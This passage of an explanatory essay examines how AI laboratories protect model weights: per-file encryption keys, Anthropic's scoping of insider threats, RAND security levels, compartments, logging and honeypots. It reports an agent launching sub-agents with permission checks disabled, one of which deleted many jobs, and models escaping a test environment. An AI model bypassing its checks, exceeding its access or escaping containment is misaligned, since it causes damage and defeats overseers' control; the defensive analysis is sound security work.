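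Anthropic's 2025 report suggests that weights might eventually be kept on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, the company doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much the isolation would slow its work, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its safety goals. It had not added matching physical security. It plans to start with inference, which is also where Google DeepMind thought enclaves would be easiest to introduce.

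### Making a stolen account less useful

Several of Anthropic's other controls deal with a thief who has an employee's login details. A key server would treat the thief as the employee and unwrap the key to any file the employee may read. The February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls, none of which is a separate key for each file. The table gives the seven not covered elsewhere in this section, with the gap in per-file key protection that each helps to fill.

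| Anthropic's control | Gap in per-file keys |
|---|---|
| Employees log in with physical security keys | A stolen password may be enough to have file keys unwrapped |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights | A thief with valid login details can use their own computer |
| Sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved network locations | A stolen access token may work from anywhere |
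| Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour | A key server keeps accepting a stolen session until it ends |
| Technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | A permitted reader can save a decrypted copy somewhere the keys do not protect |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | An intruder on one machine may reach another that has decrypted files in memory |
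| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Malware can use a reader's permissions without stealing a key |

These controls protect better against outsiders than against employees, because a malicious researcher already has an approved laptop, a physical security key and access to the approved network.

### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic aims to protect its weights against basic insiders but places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3.

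This exclusion became broader in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows that the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but read literally, it excludes every employee who can request access to the weights, however unskilled at stealing them.

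Those employees still need a second person's approval and are subject to the limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop them. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

File keys would do little to fill this gap, because they are weakest against many of the same people.

| Person | Anthropic's category | Would file keys keep the checkpoint from them? |
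|---|---|---|
| Employee who cannot request access to systems that process weights | Basic | Yes, even if they obtained the encrypted files |
| Researcher who can request temporary access | Sophisticated | Not after someone approves the request |
| Administrator with root access to the machines that run the model | Sophisticated | No |
| Storage administrator | Unclear, because storing encrypted weights may not count as processing them | Yes, if someone else controls the keys |

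The storage administrator is the most promising case, and Hadoop's separation between storage and key administrators would cover it.

Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review on ai.rud.is, they remained out of scope in the August edition, where Anthropic added that no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard.

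### What a higher standard would require

RAND, a US research institute, published five security levels for model weights in 2024, based on the attackers each should be able to stop. Level 3 covers organised cybercriminals and insiders, so it differs from ASL-3 on insiders despite the shared number. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 covers those states' highest-priority operations.

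RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and authorising fewer people to use the weights. File keys can't substitute for either measure. If a laboratory leaves decrypted copies of a checkpoint on 20 machines, any of those machines' administrators may be able to read it, even if the original is encrypted. If 200 researchers have permission to load the checkpoint, the key server will unwrap the same 64 file keys for all of them. RAND also recommended enclaves to protect weights while a program is using them.

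Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, calls for security roughly at RAND's level 4 once AI systems can automate AI research. It also requires that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong internal compartments, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

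This aim would be hard to meet if one executive or engineer could use the last parent key alone. The laboratory could split that key among several people or require several to approve its use. But Anthropic presents the standard as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. The policy's own plan for that stage relies more on detecting misconduct, by keeping detailed records and using AI to look for problems in them.

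### Dividing staff by project

Per-file keys can keep a researcher out of a file only if the laboratory has decided that the researcher does not need it. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 come closest to describing such decisions. They include several clearance levels, data classification and detailed permissions for each role, and they cover training techniques as well as other sensitive assets. Anthropic also planned to separate different types of assets, so that an attacker who reached one type would not automatically reach the others. The 2025 report lists role-based permissions that give employees only the access they need, but does not describe the planned clearance levels in the same detail.

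The same plans include research tools that let employees work without direct access to the weights. A researcher who sends inputs to a model and studies its outputs doesn't need a file key, which avoids the risk that they will save a copy of the decrypted weights.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun limiting employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products. During the development of its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to it. Such rules address a risk that encryption cannot, because an employee can explain a training method to a competitor from memory, without copying a file.

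A laboratory that restricts people to projects can also give each project its own parent key, as with the ten Hadoop zones. Anyone who controls a training job that needs all ten keys would then need closer supervision than the members of any one team.

### Records of what insiders do

A laboratory needs more than a key server's log to tell a training job from a thief using the job's account. Other useful records include who started the job, which code it ran and where its output went.

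Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027. It intends to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. This would help catch misuse by people with legitimate access, which file keys and approvals cannot easily prevent. The records would also reveal a great deal about the company's research, so Anthropic would have to restrict who could read them.

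Its 2024 plans also include honeypots, which are decoys, such as fake model weights, that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Per-file keys could make attempts to open them easier to detect. If the key server logged requests by file, a single request for a decoy's key would be suspicious, even if the requester had not yet copied anything. A log that named only the storage bucket, as with S3 Bucket Keys, would not distinguish that request from ordinary ones.

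### Software agents as insiders

Anthropic counts AI systems as insiders in its policy and roadmap. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies and others who use AI models in high-stakes work should treat the models as possible insider threats, because they can misuse authorised access. In July 2026, Anthropic began an investigation after OpenAI disclosed that models had used an unknown vulnerability to break out of a sealed test environment.

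An agent that works under a researcher's account can have the same file keys unwrapped as the researcher. A laboratory could instead give the agent its own account, with permission for only the 100 shards it needs to clean. Separate parent keys would then limit the agent's access much as they limit a human engineer's, as long as the agent could not use a more powerful account.

An incident in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how an agent can escape such restrictions. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because its monitoring did not cover the employee or the agents. The company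 learned of the incident only because the jobs had disappeared.

File keys would not have prevented the deletions, because a job can be deleted without being decrypted. Anthropic has since added controls that it believes would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. At the end of August, it said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

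### The access failures disclosed in August 2026

The August Risk Report also discloses a gap in access control at the outside companies that supply Anthropic with human feedback. The gap concerned the use of models, and nobody obtained weights or customer data, so it was not a failure of file encryption.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Another model later searched the conversations. Anthropic staff read the 62 flagged ones that did not come from the company's own teams or deliberate safety testing, and found no clear misuse.

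In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which is a credential for sending requests to a model and is unrelated to file encryption. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

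Encrypting the checkpoint would not have helped in either case, because the contractors were using models that Anthropic's machines had already decrypted. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped much either, since a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. The laboratory has to control these users' accounts and monitor what they ask.

The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged, so for eleven months Anthropic lacked this evidence of the fault's effects. S3 Bucket Keys also weaken both checks and logging, though on a smaller scale.
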